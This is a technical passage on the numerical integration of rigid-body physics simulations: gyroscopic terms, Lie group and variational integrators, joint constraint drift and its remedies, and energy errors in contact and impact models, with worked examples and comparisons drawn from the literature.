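A freely tumbling body can gain energy from the integrator even if the model contains no motor, spring or contact. The cause is a term that appears in the equations of rotation, but not in those for point masses, because a body's resistance to turning depends on the axis.

### Euler's equations

The inertia matrix I describes this resistance. For masses mᵢ at positions rᵢ relative to the centre of mass,

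I = Σ mᵢ(|rᵢ|² 1 − rᵢrᵢᵀ)

where 1 stands for the identity matrix. The angular velocity ω is a vector along the axis of rotation, and its length is the rate of turning in radians per second. The body's angular momentum is Iω and its kinetic energy is ½ω·Iω. Every rigid body has three perpendicular principal axes. In a frame that turns with the body and lies along these axes, I is constant and diagonal, and its three entries are the principal moments. Iω points along ω only if the body spins around a principal axis.

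Let R be the rotation matrix that converts vectors from the body's frame to the room's frame. Without outside torque, the angular momentum in the room, RIω, is constant. Setting its rate of change to zero gives Euler's equations:

Iω̇ = −ω × Iω

The right-hand side is the gyroscopic torque, τ. It appears because a vector that is constant in the room turns relative to the body, not because a physical force acts. The power it supplies is ω·τ = −ω·(ω × Iω), which is zero because the cross product is perpendicular to ω, so the exact motion conserves kinetic energy. τ is also perpendicular to the angular momentum Iω, so the length of that vector stays constant too.

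### Why an explicit step adds energy

An explicit step in the body's frame calculates τ from the old angular velocity ω and moves to Ω = ω + hI⁻¹τ. The new kinetic energy is

½Ω·IΩ = ½ω·Iω + h ω·τ + ½h² τᵀI⁻¹τ

The middle term is zero because τ does no work. The last term is positive for every non-zero τ because all three principal moments are positive. Each step therefore adds ½h²τᵀI⁻¹τ to the energy, unless the body spins exactly around a principal axis, in which case τ is zero.

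Suppose a flat plate with I = diag(1, 2, 3) kg m² rotates at ω = (10, 10, 10) radians per second, and the time step is h = 0.01 seconds. The gyroscopic torque is (−100, 200, −100) newton-metres. After one step, the angular velocity is (9, 11, 9.667) radians per second. The kinetic energy has risen from 300 to about 301.7 joules, and the magnitude of the angular momentum has grown by 0.2 percent.

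At this rate the body gains about 167 joules per simulated second, and the rate increases. Doubling the spin around a given axis quadruples τ and the kinetic energy but makes the energy gain per step sixteen times as large. The relative gain per step therefore quadruples, whereas it was constant for explicit Euler on a spring. As on the spring, a smaller h slows the gain but does not stop it.

### Dropping the torque or treating it implicitly

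Some physics engines leave out the gyroscopic torque. The angular velocity ω of a free body then never changes, so its kinetic energy is exactly constant and this source of spin-up disappears. But the angular momentum Iω, which should also be constant, changes direction unless the body spins around a principal axis. In the example, Iω is 22 degrees from ω and rotates around it with the body, so its direction changes by 44 degrees in half a turn, which takes 0.18 seconds.

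An optimizer could exploit this error. Suppose a floating robot throws the plate and catches it half a turn later. The plate's angular momentum still has a magnitude of 37.4 kg m²/s, but its direction has changed, so the vector differs from the original by 28.3 kg m²/s. The robot and plate have therefore changed their combined angular momentum without touching anything else. The simulation also fails to reproduce real behaviour, such as the tumbling of a book thrown with a spin around its middle axis.

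The other common remedy calculates the torque from the new angular velocity:

I(Ω − ω) = −h Ω × IΩ

Multiplying both sides by Ω makes the right-hand side zero. Rearranging what remains gives

½Ω·IΩ = ½ω·Iω − ½(Ω − ω)·I(Ω − ω)

The energy therefore cannot rise at any step size. It falls at every step until the body spins around a principal axis, much as implicit Euler damps a frictionless spring. In the example, the energy drops from 300 to 298.5 joules, while the explicit step raises it by slightly more.

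Claude Lacoursière proposed an implicit treatment of gyroscopic forces in 2006. In 2015 Erin Catto, who wrote the Box2D physics engine, presented a version for games that saves time by taking only one iteration of Newton's method, a standard equation solver. For the plate this gives 298.4 joules, close to the full solution. But the proof above applies only when the program solves the equation completely. At ω = (200, 200, 200), where the plate turns through more than half a revolution per step, a single Newton iteration multiplies the energy by almost 24. Such a spin is far too fast for the step size, but an optimizer may well produce one.

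### Keeping the orientation a rotation

The program also has to update the orientation R. Its exact rate of change is Rω̂, where ω̂ is the matrix that turns any vector x into ω × x. An explicit Euler step would replace R with R(1 + hω̂), which is not a rotation matrix because it stretches every vector perpendicular to ω by a factor of √(1 + h²|ω|²). The plate would stretch by 1.5 percent per step, and if ω stayed constant, it would be 4.4 times as wide after one second.

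Many programs instead store the orientation as a unit quaternion, four numbers whose squares add up to 1. Adding an increment breaks this condition too, so programs usually rescale the quaternion after each step.

The sum of two rotation matrices is generally not a rotation, but their product always is. Rotations form a Lie group, a smooth set whose members can be multiplied and inverted without leaving the set. A Lie group integrator uses this property by updating the orientation with a multiplication, Rₙ₊₁ = RₙF, where F is a rotation calculated from the angular velocity. The exponential map,

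F = exp(hω̂)

turns the body around ω through the angle h|ω|. The Cayley map,

F = cay(hω̂) = (1 − ½hω̂)⁻¹(1 + ½hω̂)

uses the same axis but the slightly smaller angle 2 arctan(h|ω|/2), and it needs no trigonometric functions. For the plate, the angle is 0.25 percent too small. An explicit Euler step on a quaternion, followed by rescaling, produces exactly the same rotation as the Cayley map.

An integrator can keep the orientation a valid rotation and still get the energy wrong. Suppose a program holds the plate's angular momentum fixed in the room's frame and turns the plate by exp(hω̂), using the angular velocity from the start of the step. The orientation remains a rotation and the angular momentum is exact, but the energy rises from 300 to 301.6 joules. To leading order in h, the gain is again ½h²τᵀI⁻¹τ. Because the angular momentum is fixed, the energy cannot exceed the square of the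 angular momentum's magnitude divided by twice the smallest principal moment of inertia. For the plate this limit is 700 joules, reached when it spins around the axis with the smallest moment.

### One variational step for a free body

A variational integrator also turns the body by multiplication, but it chooses the rotation from a discrete action. Colombo and colleagues give such a method, based on the Cayley map, for a body whose Lagrangian may change with time. For a free body without damping, their equations simplify. Let μₙ be the angular momentum in the body's frame, and let ξ be the unknown angular velocity for the step. The program first solves

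μₙ = Iξ + ½h ξ × Iξ + ¼h²(ξ·Iξ) ξ

for the three components of ξ. It then calculates

F = cay(hξ̂)  
Rₙ₊₁ = RₙF  
μₙ₊₁ = Fᵀμₙ

For the plate, μₙ is (10, 20, 30). The solver finds ξ = (9.354, 10.381, 9.790), and the new momentum is (8.984, 21.831, 29.029). The kinetic energy changes from 300 to 299.95 joules, an error about 36 times smaller than the explicit step's.

As in the quadrotor equations of Teng and colleagues, the angular momentum in the room is exactly constant:

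Rₙ₊₁μₙ₊₁ = RₙFFᵀμₙ = Rₙμₙ

This holds for any rotation F, so stopping the solver early does not affect the angular momentum, but it does affect the energy. The method also keeps R a rotation. Like every variational integrator, it is symplectic, so its energy error stays bounded under the usual conditions.

To conserve the energy exactly as well, a program can apply the midpoint rule to Euler's equations. With ω̄ = ½(ω + Ω), the rule is

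I(Ω − ω) = −h ω̄ × Iω̄

Multiplying by ω̄ shows that the energy does not change. If the program then turns the body by cay(hω̄̂), the method also conserves the angular momentum vector exactly in the room's frame. However, the method is not symplectic, as the Ge–Marsden theorem would lead us to expect.

| Method, one step for the plate | Kinetic energy (start: 300 J) | Angular momentum |
|---|---|---|
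| Explicit step | 301.67 J | 0.2 percent too long |
| Gyroscopic torque dropped | 300 J | correct length, wrong direction |
| Implicit torque, fully solved | 298.54 J | 0.2 percent too short |
| Explicit ω with exponential map | 301.57 J | exact |
| Variational step with Cayley map | 299.95 J | exact |
| Midpoint rule with Cayley map | 300 J | exact |

Colombo and colleagues also extend the variational method to several bodies whose torques on one another depend on their relative orientations. Without damping, the total angular momentum is exactly constant, even if the coupling strength changes with time.

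### Long-run tests

The same paper simulates a lightly damped body for 200,000 steps of 0.05 time units. The angular momentum, weighted to offset the damping, stayed constant to about one part in 10¹³, and the energy stayed within 0.44 percent of the exact decay law. This test is easier than its length suggests, because the damping slows the body so much that it tumbles only as much in 10,000 time units as it would in 1,000 without damping.

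Colombo and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which the body's inertia rises and falls periodically, so that the motion never dies away. They compared the change in the body's energy with the energy the changing inertia should supply. Over 1,000 time units, the two differed by at most 0.24 percent of the initial energy with a time step of 0.05, and by at most 0.06 percent with a time step of 0.025.

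Ordinary high-order methods drift in such tests, even when they keep the orientation valid. Vivek and colleagues simulated a free rigid body for 30 minutes with a step of 0.01 seconds. Fourth-order Runge–Kutta with rescaled quaternions drifted in energy and in the length of the angular momentum. So did the Runge–Kutta–Munthe-Kaas method, which does its arithmetic on rotation increments and then applies the exponential map. Structure-preserving integrators with the exponential and Cayley maps behaved well. The two Runge–Kutta methods also drifted on a heavy top, a body that turns around a fixed point under gravity.

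Neither paper's free-body tests used a physically possible body. No principal moment of inertia can exceed the sum of the other two, but Vivek and colleagues used moments of 1, 10 and 100, and Colombo and colleagues used 2, 1 and 0.5. The conservation proofs do not need this condition, so the tests still check the methods, but the measured drift rates may not apply to real machines.

A symplectic method may be more useful than one that conserves energy and angular momentum exactly. In *Hamilton-Pontryagin Integrators on Lie Groups*, Bou-Rabee (2007) compared the two kinds of method on an underwater vehicle, whose motion can be chaotic. He plotted the points where each computed path crossed a chosen plane in the space of states, because regular motion traces curves there while chaotic motion leaves scattered points. The variational methods, which are symplectic, gave the right picture at steps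 from 0.0125 to 0.05. A method that conserved only momentum gave the right picture at a step of 0.003125 but got worse as the step grew towards 0.0125, and making it conserve energy as well helped only marginally.

The most detailed recent figures for a heavy top are in *Simpson Variational Integrator for Nonlinear Systems* by Rojas-Quintero, Dubois and Jourdan (2025). They used the measurements of a real toy top, which spins at 252 radians per second while its axis nods every 1.85 seconds. The exact motion has a known formula, so they could check the tilt as well as the energy. They compared the implicit midpoint rule, fourth-order Runge–Kutta and a fourth-order variational method that approximates the action with Simpson's rule. The table gives their largest relative errors at a time step of one hundredth of the nodding period.

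| Method | Energy, 1 period | Energy, 1,000 periods | Tilt, 10 periods | Tilt, 1,000 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit midpoint | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 55 percent | 2,100 percent |
| Runge–Kutta | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.4 percent | 2,100 percent |
| Simpson variational | 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 percent | 0.9 percent |

A tilt error of 2,100 percent means that the computed top is at its greatest tilt, 60 degrees, when the real one is almost upright. The midpoint rule reached this error within 100 periods, although its energy was never wrong by more than three parts per million. The Runge–Kutta energy error grew steadily but stayed below the midpoint rule's for roughly 600 periods, or about 18 minutes of simulated time. At half the step size, the Runge–Kutta error was still smaller after 1,000 periods. For a short robot simulation with small steps, an accurate method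 whose energy drifts can therefore have a smaller energy error than a second-order method without drift.

Rojas-Quintero and colleagues obtained these results under favourable conditions. They calculated with 64 digits, so rounding error did not affect them. They also described the orientation by three angles, and because the energy of a symmetric top does not depend on the angle of spin, the top could turn through about three quarters of a revolution in one step. A Cayley step can't represent a turn of half a revolution or more, so an integrator that uses it would need much shorter steps for a body spinning this fast.

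## Joints and constraint drift

A robot arm is a chain of rigid bodies, and its joints rule out most of the motions that the bodies could make separately. A program can build this restriction into its variables or impose it with forces. *Variational Integrators and Graph-Based Solvers for Multibody Dynamics in Maximal Coordinates* (Brüdigam, Sosnowski and colleagues, 2023) calls the first option minimal coordinates and the second maximal coordinates.

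In minimal coordinates, the state contains only the joint angles and their speeds. A double pendulum in a plane has two position variables, and its hinges cannot come apart because no pair of angles describes a broken hinge. In maximal coordinates, each link has its own position and orientation, so the same pendulum has six position variables, with four equations requiring the links to meet at the hinges. At every step, the program has to find constraint forces that satisfy these equations.

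Minimal coordinates also have drawbacks. The inertia depends on the joint angles, which makes Störmer–Verlet implicit. A mechanism with a closed loop, such as an exoskeleton strapped to both the upper arm and the forearm, needs explicit constraints even in joint coordinates.

### A pendulum whose rod changes length

Take a pendulum with a mass of 1 kg at the point (x, y) and a rod of length 1 from the origin. The constraint is

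g = ½(x² + y² − 1) = 0

Near the correct length, g is simply the error in the rod's length. The rod pulls along its own direction with a strength λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, so the equations of motion are

ẍ = −λx  
ÿ = −λy − 9.81

To find λ, differentiate the constraint twice, set g̈ to zero and substitute the accelerations:

λ = (ẋ² + ẏ² − 9.81y)/(x² + y²)

This λ keeps g̈ at zero, but it doesn't correct errors in g or ġ. If the length error is g₀ and is changing at the rate ġ₀, it becomes g₀ + ġ₀t after a time t. Every step of the integrator adds new errors of both kinds, so the computed motion gradually leaves the states the joint allows, which is called constraint drift.

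Suppose we switch gravity off and let the mass circle at 2 metres per second, using semi-implicit Euler with h = 0.01 seconds. The velocities in this method are half a step away in time from the positions, so a starting velocity at right angles to the rod in effect includes an inward component of 2 centimetres per second. The condition g̈ = 0 does not remove this component. The rod shortens by 2 percent in the first second and settles at about 0.71 metres within a minute, once further integration errors have cancelled the inward motion. By then the kinetic energy has doubled from 2 to 4 joules.

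A real rod does no work here, because its force is at right angles to the motion. The simulated rod pulls inwards on a mass that is moving inwards, so it does work. Semi-implicit Euler is not symplectic for this problem, because the rod's force depends on the velocity.

More accurate integrators drift too. Brüdigam and colleagues simulated three links joined in a closed loop with a step of 0.01 seconds. The links drifted apart under a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method that enforced the constraints on accelerations, but not under a first-order variational integrator that enforced them on positions.

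### Baumgarte stabilization and error reduction

In 1972, Joachim Baumgarte proposed replacing g̈ = 0 with

g̈ + 2αġ + β²g = 0

This is the equation of a damped spring. If α = β, the error decays at roughly the rate α without oscillating. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) contrasts Baumgarte's method, which adjusts the acceleration before the step, with projection, which corrects the positions and velocities after it.

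For the pendulum, the method adds a force of −(2αġ + β²g) along the rod. Multiplying by ġ gives the power that this force supplies:

−2αġ² − β²gġ

The first term only removes energy. The second is the rate at which a spring of stiffness β² releases its stored energy, ½β²g². With β = 20 per second, a length error of 1 centimetre corresponds to 20 millijoules. The integrator's error, not a physical force, stretched this spring, and the correcting force then turns some of the stored energy into motion.

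On the circling mass, setting α = β = 20 per second keeps the rod within about 2 millimetres of its correct length and the kinetic energy within 0.4 percent. Larger values hold the joint more tightly but create very fast motion that slows the simulation, as *Control and Simulation of Motion of Constrained Multibody Systems Based on Projection* (2022) points out. Stabilization methods quite often produce spurious oscillations, according to *On the simulation of multibody systems with holonomic constraints*.

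Game-style physics engines usually work with velocities instead of accelerations. The user guide of ODE, the Open Dynamics Engine, defines an error-reduction parameter (ERP) as the proportion of a joint's error that the engine tries to fix in the next step. The default is 0.2. At 0 the bodies eventually drift apart, and the guide advises against 1 because internal approximations prevent a complete correction. In effect, the engine requires

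ġ = −(ERP/h) g

instead of ġ = 0. With h = 0.01 seconds, the default removes the error at an initial rate of 20 per second, similar to the Baumgarte example.

ODE combines the ERP with a softness parameter, constraint force mixing (CFM), and together they can reproduce any spring and damper. Suppose the joint force f comes from a spring of stiffness k and a damper of strength c, both evaluated at the end of the step:

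f = −k(g + hġ) − cġ

Dividing by hk + c and rearranging gives

ġ + f/(hk + c) = −[hk/(hk + c)] g/h

The fraction in square brackets is the ERP, and 1/(hk + c) is the CFM.

Correcting a joint error can add energy to the simulation. If two 1 kg blocks are at rest and their joint has separated by 1 centimetre, then with an ERP of 0.2, no softness and h = 0.01 seconds, the engine makes the gap close at 0.2 metres per second. Each block moves at 0.1 metres per second, so the kinetic energy rises from zero to 10 millijoules. In the next step the gap is 8 millimetres and the energy falls to 6.4 millijoules, so the engine removes the added energy as the joint closes. But if the joint is a gripper that releases after the first step, the blocks keep their 10 millijoules. At h = 0.001 seconds, the same gap and ERP would produce 1 joule.

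The correction can also change the angular momentum. The forces on the two blocks are equal and opposite, but they act at points on either side of the gap, so they produce a net torque unless they point along the line between those points. Researchers at RSL, ETH Zurich, set the ERP to zero when they compared robot simulators, partly because the artificial force preserves neither energy nor momentum.

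### SHAKE and RATTLE

Jean-Paul Ryckaert, Giovanni Ciccotti and Herman Berendsen published SHAKE in 1977 for simulating molecules. It adds a constraint force to Störmer–Verlet and chooses the force so that the next positions satisfy the constraint. With M for the masses and U for the potential energy, each step solves

qₙ₊₁ = 2qₙ − qₙ₋₁ − h²M⁻¹[∇U(qₙ) + λ∇g(qₙ)]  
g(qₙ₊₁) = 0

for the new positions and the multiplier λ. Length errors cannot build up, because the program imposes the constraint itself at every step. SHAKE estimates the momentum from the positions one step before and one step after, and this estimate need not satisfy the velocity condition ġ = 0.

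Hans Andersen's RATTLE (1983) corrects this. Hairer and colleagues explain that the last half kick in the half-kick form of Störmer–Verlet needs a multiplier that SHAKE computes only in the following step. Andersen used a separate multiplier μ and chose it to satisfy the velocity condition.

1. Apply half a kick, including the constraint force at the old position: P = pₙ − ½h[∇U(qₙ) + λ∇g(qₙ)].
2. Move the bodies: qₙ₊₁ = qₙ + hM⁻¹P. Choose λ so that g(qₙ₊₁) = 0.
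3. Apply the other half kick at the new position: pₙ₊₁ = P − ½h[∇U(qₙ₊₁) + μ∇g(qₙ₊₁)]. Choose μ so that ∇g(qₙ₊₁)·M⁻¹pₙ₊₁ = 0.

The circling mass starts at (1, 0) with velocity (0, 2), and h = 0.01. The first half kick gives P = (−0.0200, 2), which moves the mass to (0.9998, 0.0200), exactly 1 metre from the origin. At the new position, P has an outward component of 0.02 metres per second. The second half kick removes it, leaving a velocity of (−0.0400, 1.9996) with magnitude still exactly 2. The only error is in the angle, which is arcsin 0.02 instead of 0.02.

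Finding λ here requires solving one quadratic equation. Larger systems have many coupled multipliers, and stopping the solver early leaves an error in the constraints.

Ben Leimkuhler and Robert Skeel proved in 1994 that RATTLE is symplectic. If λ were a fixed number, the constraint kick would be an ordinary kick from the potential energy λg and would preserve area. But λ differs between neighbouring states, which adds terms that could change the area. For two small displacements of the state, these terms are products of the change in λ along one displacement and the change in g along the other. They vanish because the constraint holds at every permitted state, so g does not change along either displacement. The same argument covers μ at the new position. The move between the two kicks is exact free motion, which also preserves area.

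The energy error therefore stays bounded under the usual conditions, including a fixed step size. Hairer and colleagues tested RATTLE on a particle moving on a unit sphere and attracted to a fixed point on it. With a large step of 0.07, the energy oscillated around the correct value, and the error stayed below 0.114 in scaled units over very long times.

Brüdigam and colleagues compared their variational integrator with another that also enforces the constraints on the velocities. They tested both on a linkage whose bars line up during the motion, which makes the constraint equations degenerate. At a step of 0.01 seconds, the energy error of their integrator stayed bounded, while the other method's grew even though it satisfied the constraints more closely. At 0.001 seconds, there was almost no difference between the methods.

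### Projection after the step

A simpler remedy for drift is to take an ordinary step without the rod, move the mass to the nearest point at the correct distance, and remove the part of its velocity that points along the rod. Both constraints hold after every step, as with RATTLE.

The energy, however, is wrong. A mass with speed s first moves a distance hs along the tangent. Moving it back to the circle leaves it turned through an angle of arctan(hs), and removing the velocity along the rod reduces the speed to

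s′ = s/√(1 + h²s²)

So 1/s² grows by h² at every step. With h = 0.01, a mass that starts at 2 metres per second loses half its kinetic energy in 25 seconds. The step is not symplectic, because it multiplies areas in the plane of angle and speed by (1 + h²s²)^(−3/2), which is less than 1. RATTLE's step turns the mass through arcsin(hs) and leaves its speed unchanged, which preserves area exactly.

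### Position-based dynamics

Position-based dynamics, widely used in games and animation, enforces constraints by moving the bodies directly, without first calculating constraint forces. *Detailed Rigid Body Simulation with Extended Position Based Dynamics* (Müller, Macklin and colleagues, 2020) describes the steps. The program updates the velocities with outside forces such as gravity, moves the bodies, and then shifts them until they satisfy the constraints. Finally, it sets each body's velocity to its change in position over the whole step, divided by h. Each shift moves a pair of bodies by distances inversely proportional to their masses, which conserves momentum. An extended version, XPBD, allows joints with a chosen physical stiffness.

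On the circling mass, position-based dynamics differs from SHAKE only in shifting the mass parallel to the rod's new direction instead of its old one. This makes it a form of implicit Euler, with the same artificial damping. To leading order, 1/s² grows by 2h² per step, twice as fast as with simple projection.

The table compares the methods on the circling mass after 25 seconds. The step is 0.01 seconds except in the last row, where ten substeps replace each step.

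| Method | Rod length | Kinetic energy (start: 2 J) |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint on accelerations only | 0.72 m | 3.8 J |
| Baumgarte, α = β = 20 per second | 0.998 m | 2.01 J |
| RATTLE | 1 m | 2 J |
| Projection after each step | 1 m | 1.0 J |
| Position-based dynamics | 1 m | 0.67 J |
| Position-based dynamics, ten substeps | 1 m | 1.67 J |

Substeps are the standard way to reduce the loss. A program with a fixed time budget can either pass over the constraints many times in one large step or take many small steps with one pass each. Macklin, Storey and colleagues found in *Small Steps in Physics Simulation* (2019) that small steps gave much less damping and constraint error for the same work. Müller claims in *The Pendulum Challenge* that a demonstration with 50 substeps per sixtieth of a second has high energy conservation. At that step size, the circling mass would still lose about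 0.3 percent of its energy in the first second. The demonstration also has a switch that enforces energy conservation.

In *Survey of Rigid Body Simulation with Extended Position Based Dynamics*, Seabra, Lopes and Pereira (2023) compared the energy of their own implementation with that of PhysX and Havok, two physics engines common in the games industry. In a 30-second simulation of Newton's cradle, a row of hanging balls that pass on each other's impacts, position-based dynamics lost energy steadily, while PhysX and Havok lost it in sudden drops at the collisions. With a chain of 100 capsules holding up a heavy ball, the position-based method performed best of the three, with acceptable energy losses and negligible gains.

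With 500 capsules and the same 20 substeps, the chain gained massive amounts of energy. *Simulation Methods for Multiphysics Phenomena in Visual Computing* (2026) describes the method as strictly dissipating energy, but this fails when the solver cannot keep the constraints satisfied, as in the long chain. Seabra and colleagues suspect the step that recalculates the velocities, because it turns a large correction into a large speed. Closing the 1-centimetre gap between the two blocks gives them 0.25 joules if it happens in one step of 0.01 seconds, but 25 joules if it happens in a substep of 0.001 seconds. Macklin and colleagues met the same problem with overlapping bodies and limited the speed at which a correction can separate them.

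## Contact and impact

Unlike a joint force, a contact force acts only while two bodies touch. The energy theorem for symplectic methods assumes an energy function without kinks, but contact puts a kink in it at the surface. A program with a fixed time step also rarely ends a step exactly at that surface, so it switches the contact force on and off at slightly wrong moments.

### A bounce on a penalty spring

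Penalty contact lets bodies overlap a little and pushes them apart with a stiff spring. Suppose a unit mass flies at speed v into a wall of stiffness k, and let p be its momentum and x its depth inside the wall. In each semi-implicit Euler step of length h, the program subtracts hkx from the velocity if x is positive, and then moves the mass. Inside the wall, the mass moves as it would on an ordinary spring, so p² + kx² − hkpx stays exactly constant. Outside the wall, p² stays constant. Any error in the energy comes from the switch between the two as the mass enters or leaves the wall.

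Let d be the first sampled depth, where the mass still has speed v. Let e be the last sampled depth, from which one more kick sends the mass out at speed u. The invariant is v² + kd² − hkvd at the first of these points and u² + ke² − hkue after the last kick. Setting the two equal gives

u² − v² = k(d² − e²) − hk(vd − ue)

To leading order in kh², we can replace u by v on the right-hand side. Half of the result is the energy gained in the bounce:

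ΔE = ½k(d − e)(d + e − hv)

Both depths lie between 0 and hv. The gain multiplies out to ½k[(d² − hvd) − (e² − hve)]. If the mass arrives at a random moment within a step, d and e each take all values in this range equally often. The two terms in parentheses then have the same average, so the gains and losses cancel over many bounces.

The energy gain is largest when d is close to 0 and e equals hv/2, where it reaches kh²v²/8. For k = 10,000, h = 0.002 and v = 1, this is 0.005 joules, or 1 percent of the kinetic energy. Not every spring reaches this limit, because the duration of the contact links e to d. Calculating the contact step by step for these numbers, with d just above zero, gives a gain of 0.88 percent. A spring about 2 percent stiffer reaches the full 1 percent.

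A ball that bounces without control gains energy on some bounces and loses it on others. A controller that chooses when to land can keep the gains and avoid the losses. A gain of 0.88 percent per bounce multiplies the energy by 2.4 after a hundred bounces. The earlier result that no sequence of pushes can extract free energy from a simulated spring does not apply here, because it assumed that the spring is always attached. Evolved creatures in simulations have exploited contact errors by vibrating against the ground. Halving the time step divides the largest gain by four but does not eliminate it.

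### Sampled walls and passivity

Engineers met a related problem in haptic devices, which are motorized handles that let a person feel a simulated object. To simulate a wall, a computer reads the handle's position every T seconds, calculates the wall's force and holds it constant until the next reading. *Passive Rendering of the Virtual Wall* traces the resulting chatter, typically at 10 to 30 vibrations per second, to two errors. The held force is based on an earlier position, so it is too weak while the handle moves into the wall and too strong while it moves out. The wall also switches on late, when the handle is already inside it, so its simulated spring starts out compressed without anyone having done the work of compressing it.

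A short calculation shows how much friction the handle needs. If a person pushes in to a depth D at speed v and comes out at the same speed, the held position is on average vT/2 behind. For a wall of stiffness K, the force error is therefore KvT/2 in both directions, and the wall gives out KvTD more than it received. Viscous friction of strength b in the handle removes 2bvD over the same path. The friction outweighs the gain if

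b > KT/2

Ed Colgate and Gerd Schenkel derived the general condition in 1994. Let H(z) describe how the computed force responds to the sampled position, with z = exp(jωT) for an oscillation of frequency ω, where j is the imaginary unit. Without the on-off switch at the surface, the device is passive for every passive user exactly when

b > (T/2) · Re[(1 − z⁻¹)H(z)] / (1 − cos ωT)

at every frequency up to half the sampling rate. For a spring, H = K and the condition is again b > KT/2. If the program adds damping of strength B, calculated from the last two positions, the condition becomes b > KT/2 + B. The simulated damping therefore increases the amount of real friction that passivity requires.

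Roberts, Moore and Colgate (2024), in *A New Expression for the Passivity Bound for a Class of Sampled-Data Systems*, found that the first derivation relied on a step that was not properly justified, and supplied a rigorous proof. The condition is still sufficient when the wall only pushes, but the theorem covers only linear walls and forces held constant between readings. *A novel theory for sampled data system passivity* presents a different coupling between the continuous device and the sampled simulation, which stays passive at any sampling time.

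A simulator can add energy in the same way if one program updates the contact force every 0.002 seconds while another moves the bodies in much finer steps. With k = 10,000 and no friction, a unit mass that reaches the wall just as the force updates leaves with 38 percent more energy. With semi-implicit Euler, the mass gains less than 1 percent from the same bounce, because the method uses the new force to update the velocity before moving the mass, which compensates for the delay.

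### Restitution laws and Kane's pendulum

Many programs replace the contact spring with an instantaneous change of velocity, and a restitution coefficient sets how strongly the bodies rebound. Newton's law defines it as the speed of separation divided by the speed of approach. Poisson's law divides the impact into compression, which lasts until the bodies stop approaching, and decompression. Its coefficient is the impulse during decompression divided by the impulse during compression. In William Stronge's energetic law, the square of the coefficient is the energy the contact returns during decompression divided by the energy it absorbs during compression.

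The three coefficients are equal for a single contact without friction, but differ with friction. *The Bounds on the Coefficients of Restitution* derives limits for a rigid pendulum that strikes a fixed surface with friction. The upper limit is below 1 for Newton's coefficient, above 1 for Poisson's and exactly 1 for the energetic one. Even a value of Newton's coefficient below 1, such as 0.95, may therefore be too high for a particular impact.

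Thomas Kane found an impact in which Newton's impact law creates energy, and Glocker (2012) worked through it in full in *Energetic consistency conditions for standard impacts Part I*. The lower tip of a double pendulum, made of two 3 kg rods that are each 2 metres long, hits a horizontal floor. With restitution and friction coefficients of 0.5, the tip stops sliding and the kinetic energy rises from 0.2782 to 0.4416 joules. With a restitution coefficient of 0.7, the tip slides backwards after the impact and the energy rises to 0.7671 joules.

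Glocker's figures for the first case show where the energy comes from. An impulse does work equal to its size times the mean of the velocities before and after it.

| | Impulse | Tip velocity before → after | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor pushing up | 3.41 N s | −0.268 → 0.134 m/s | −0.229 J |
| Friction | 1.47 N s | 0.534 → 0 m/s | +0.392 J |

Friction does positive work here because it pushes the tip in the direction it was already sliding. The upward impulse alone would turn the rods so strongly that the tip would slide the other way, and friction prevents this reversal. Friction also drives the tip downwards, so the floor has to push almost three times as hard as it would without friction to give the tip the rebound speed that Newton's law prescribes.

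Glocker reduced the paradox to two equal masses and a one-way clutch that lets them move apart but not together. The first mass hits a wall at speed v and rebounds at speed v. The second mass was at rest, but the clutch stops the first from approaching it, so the second must also leave at speed v, which doubles the total kinetic energy. Friction at a contact works like a combination of such clutches.

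Newton's impact law cannot add energy if there is no friction and every coefficient lies between 0 and 1, or if all coefficients are equal, including the one for sideways motion. The sideways coefficient is normally zero, so the second condition fails whenever there is friction and any rebound. Glocker also proves that the law adds no energy if the coefficients are small enough, but for Kane's pendulum his condition covers only values up to about 0.0065. Completely inelastic impacts, where all coefficients are zero, add no energy in any combination.

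Poisson's law does better: Glocker (2013) proves in *Energetic consistency conditions for standard impacts Part II* that it never adds energy when there is no friction or only one frictional contact. He also constructs a counterexample with more than one contact, so the guarantee doesn't cover a robot standing on two feet.

### Several impacts at once

Even without friction, the conservation laws do not determine the result when several bodies collide at the same moment. Suppose a ball moving at 1 metre per second runs straight into a row of two touching balls at rest, all of equal mass. Final velocities of 0, 0 and 1 conserve energy and momentum, but so do −1/3, 2/3 and 2/3. In a real Newton's cradle, nearly all of the motion goes to the last ball.

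In *Reflections on Simultaneous Impact*, Smith, Kaufman and colleagues (2012) set five criteria for an impact solver. Touching bodies must be able to break away from each other, symmetric collisions must have symmetric results, kinetic energy must not rise, momentum must stay constant, and contacts may push but not pull. They found that none of the three common families of solvers met all five.

The row of balls and a second case show the failures. In the second case, a ball aimed exactly between two touching balls strikes both at once. All three have the same mass, and the collision loses no energy.

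| Solver | Row of three: final speeds | One ball striking two: striker; struck balls | Energy in the second case (start: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contacts solved together | −0.33, 0.67, 0.67 | −0.2; 0.69, 0.69 | 1 |
| One pair after another | 0, 0, 1 | 0.25, sideways and back; 0.87, 0.43 | 1 |
| All pairs computed separately, then applied together | 0, 0, 1 | −0.5; 0.87, 0.87 | 1.75 |
| Generalized reflections | 0, 0, 1 | −0.2; 0.69, 0.69 | 1 |

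Solving all contacts together keeps the second and third balls of the row stuck to each other. Solving one pair at a time makes the result depend on the order in which the program lists the pairs. The third solver is the dangerous one for an optimizer because it gives each struck ball the full impulse of a separate collision, which raises the total energy by 75 percent. Smith and colleagues simulated three groups of bodies for 500 seconds, and with this solver the energy exceeded the chart's range in all three.

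Their own method, generalized reflections, solves simultaneously only the contacts where bodies are approaching each other. It then checks where bodies are approaching as a result, and repeats until none are. In the row of balls, motion passes from one ball to the next like a shock wave. For partly inelastic impacts, the method takes a weighted average of the lossless and completely inelastic results. Applying restitution at every pass instead can keep a solver running forever. For example, with a coefficient of restitution of zero, each pass through the row of three balls only halves the speed of approach, so it never reaches zero.

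Satisfying the criteria takes a lot of computation in large pile-ups. In a simulation of a million balls falling into a drum, the impact solver took 138 seconds per step on average and more than two hours for the slowest step. Vouga, Smith and colleagues (2017) later determined exactly when such iterative solvers fail to finish, and gave a modification that guarantees they do.

### Velocity stepping

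The most widely applicable safeguard goes back to Jean Jacques Moreau's work in the 1980s. It does not search for the moment of impact. In each step, the program calculates the velocity u* that the bodies would have without contact, and then solves for the new velocity u and the contact impulses together. At each contact, the impulse λ and the new speed of separation s must satisfy

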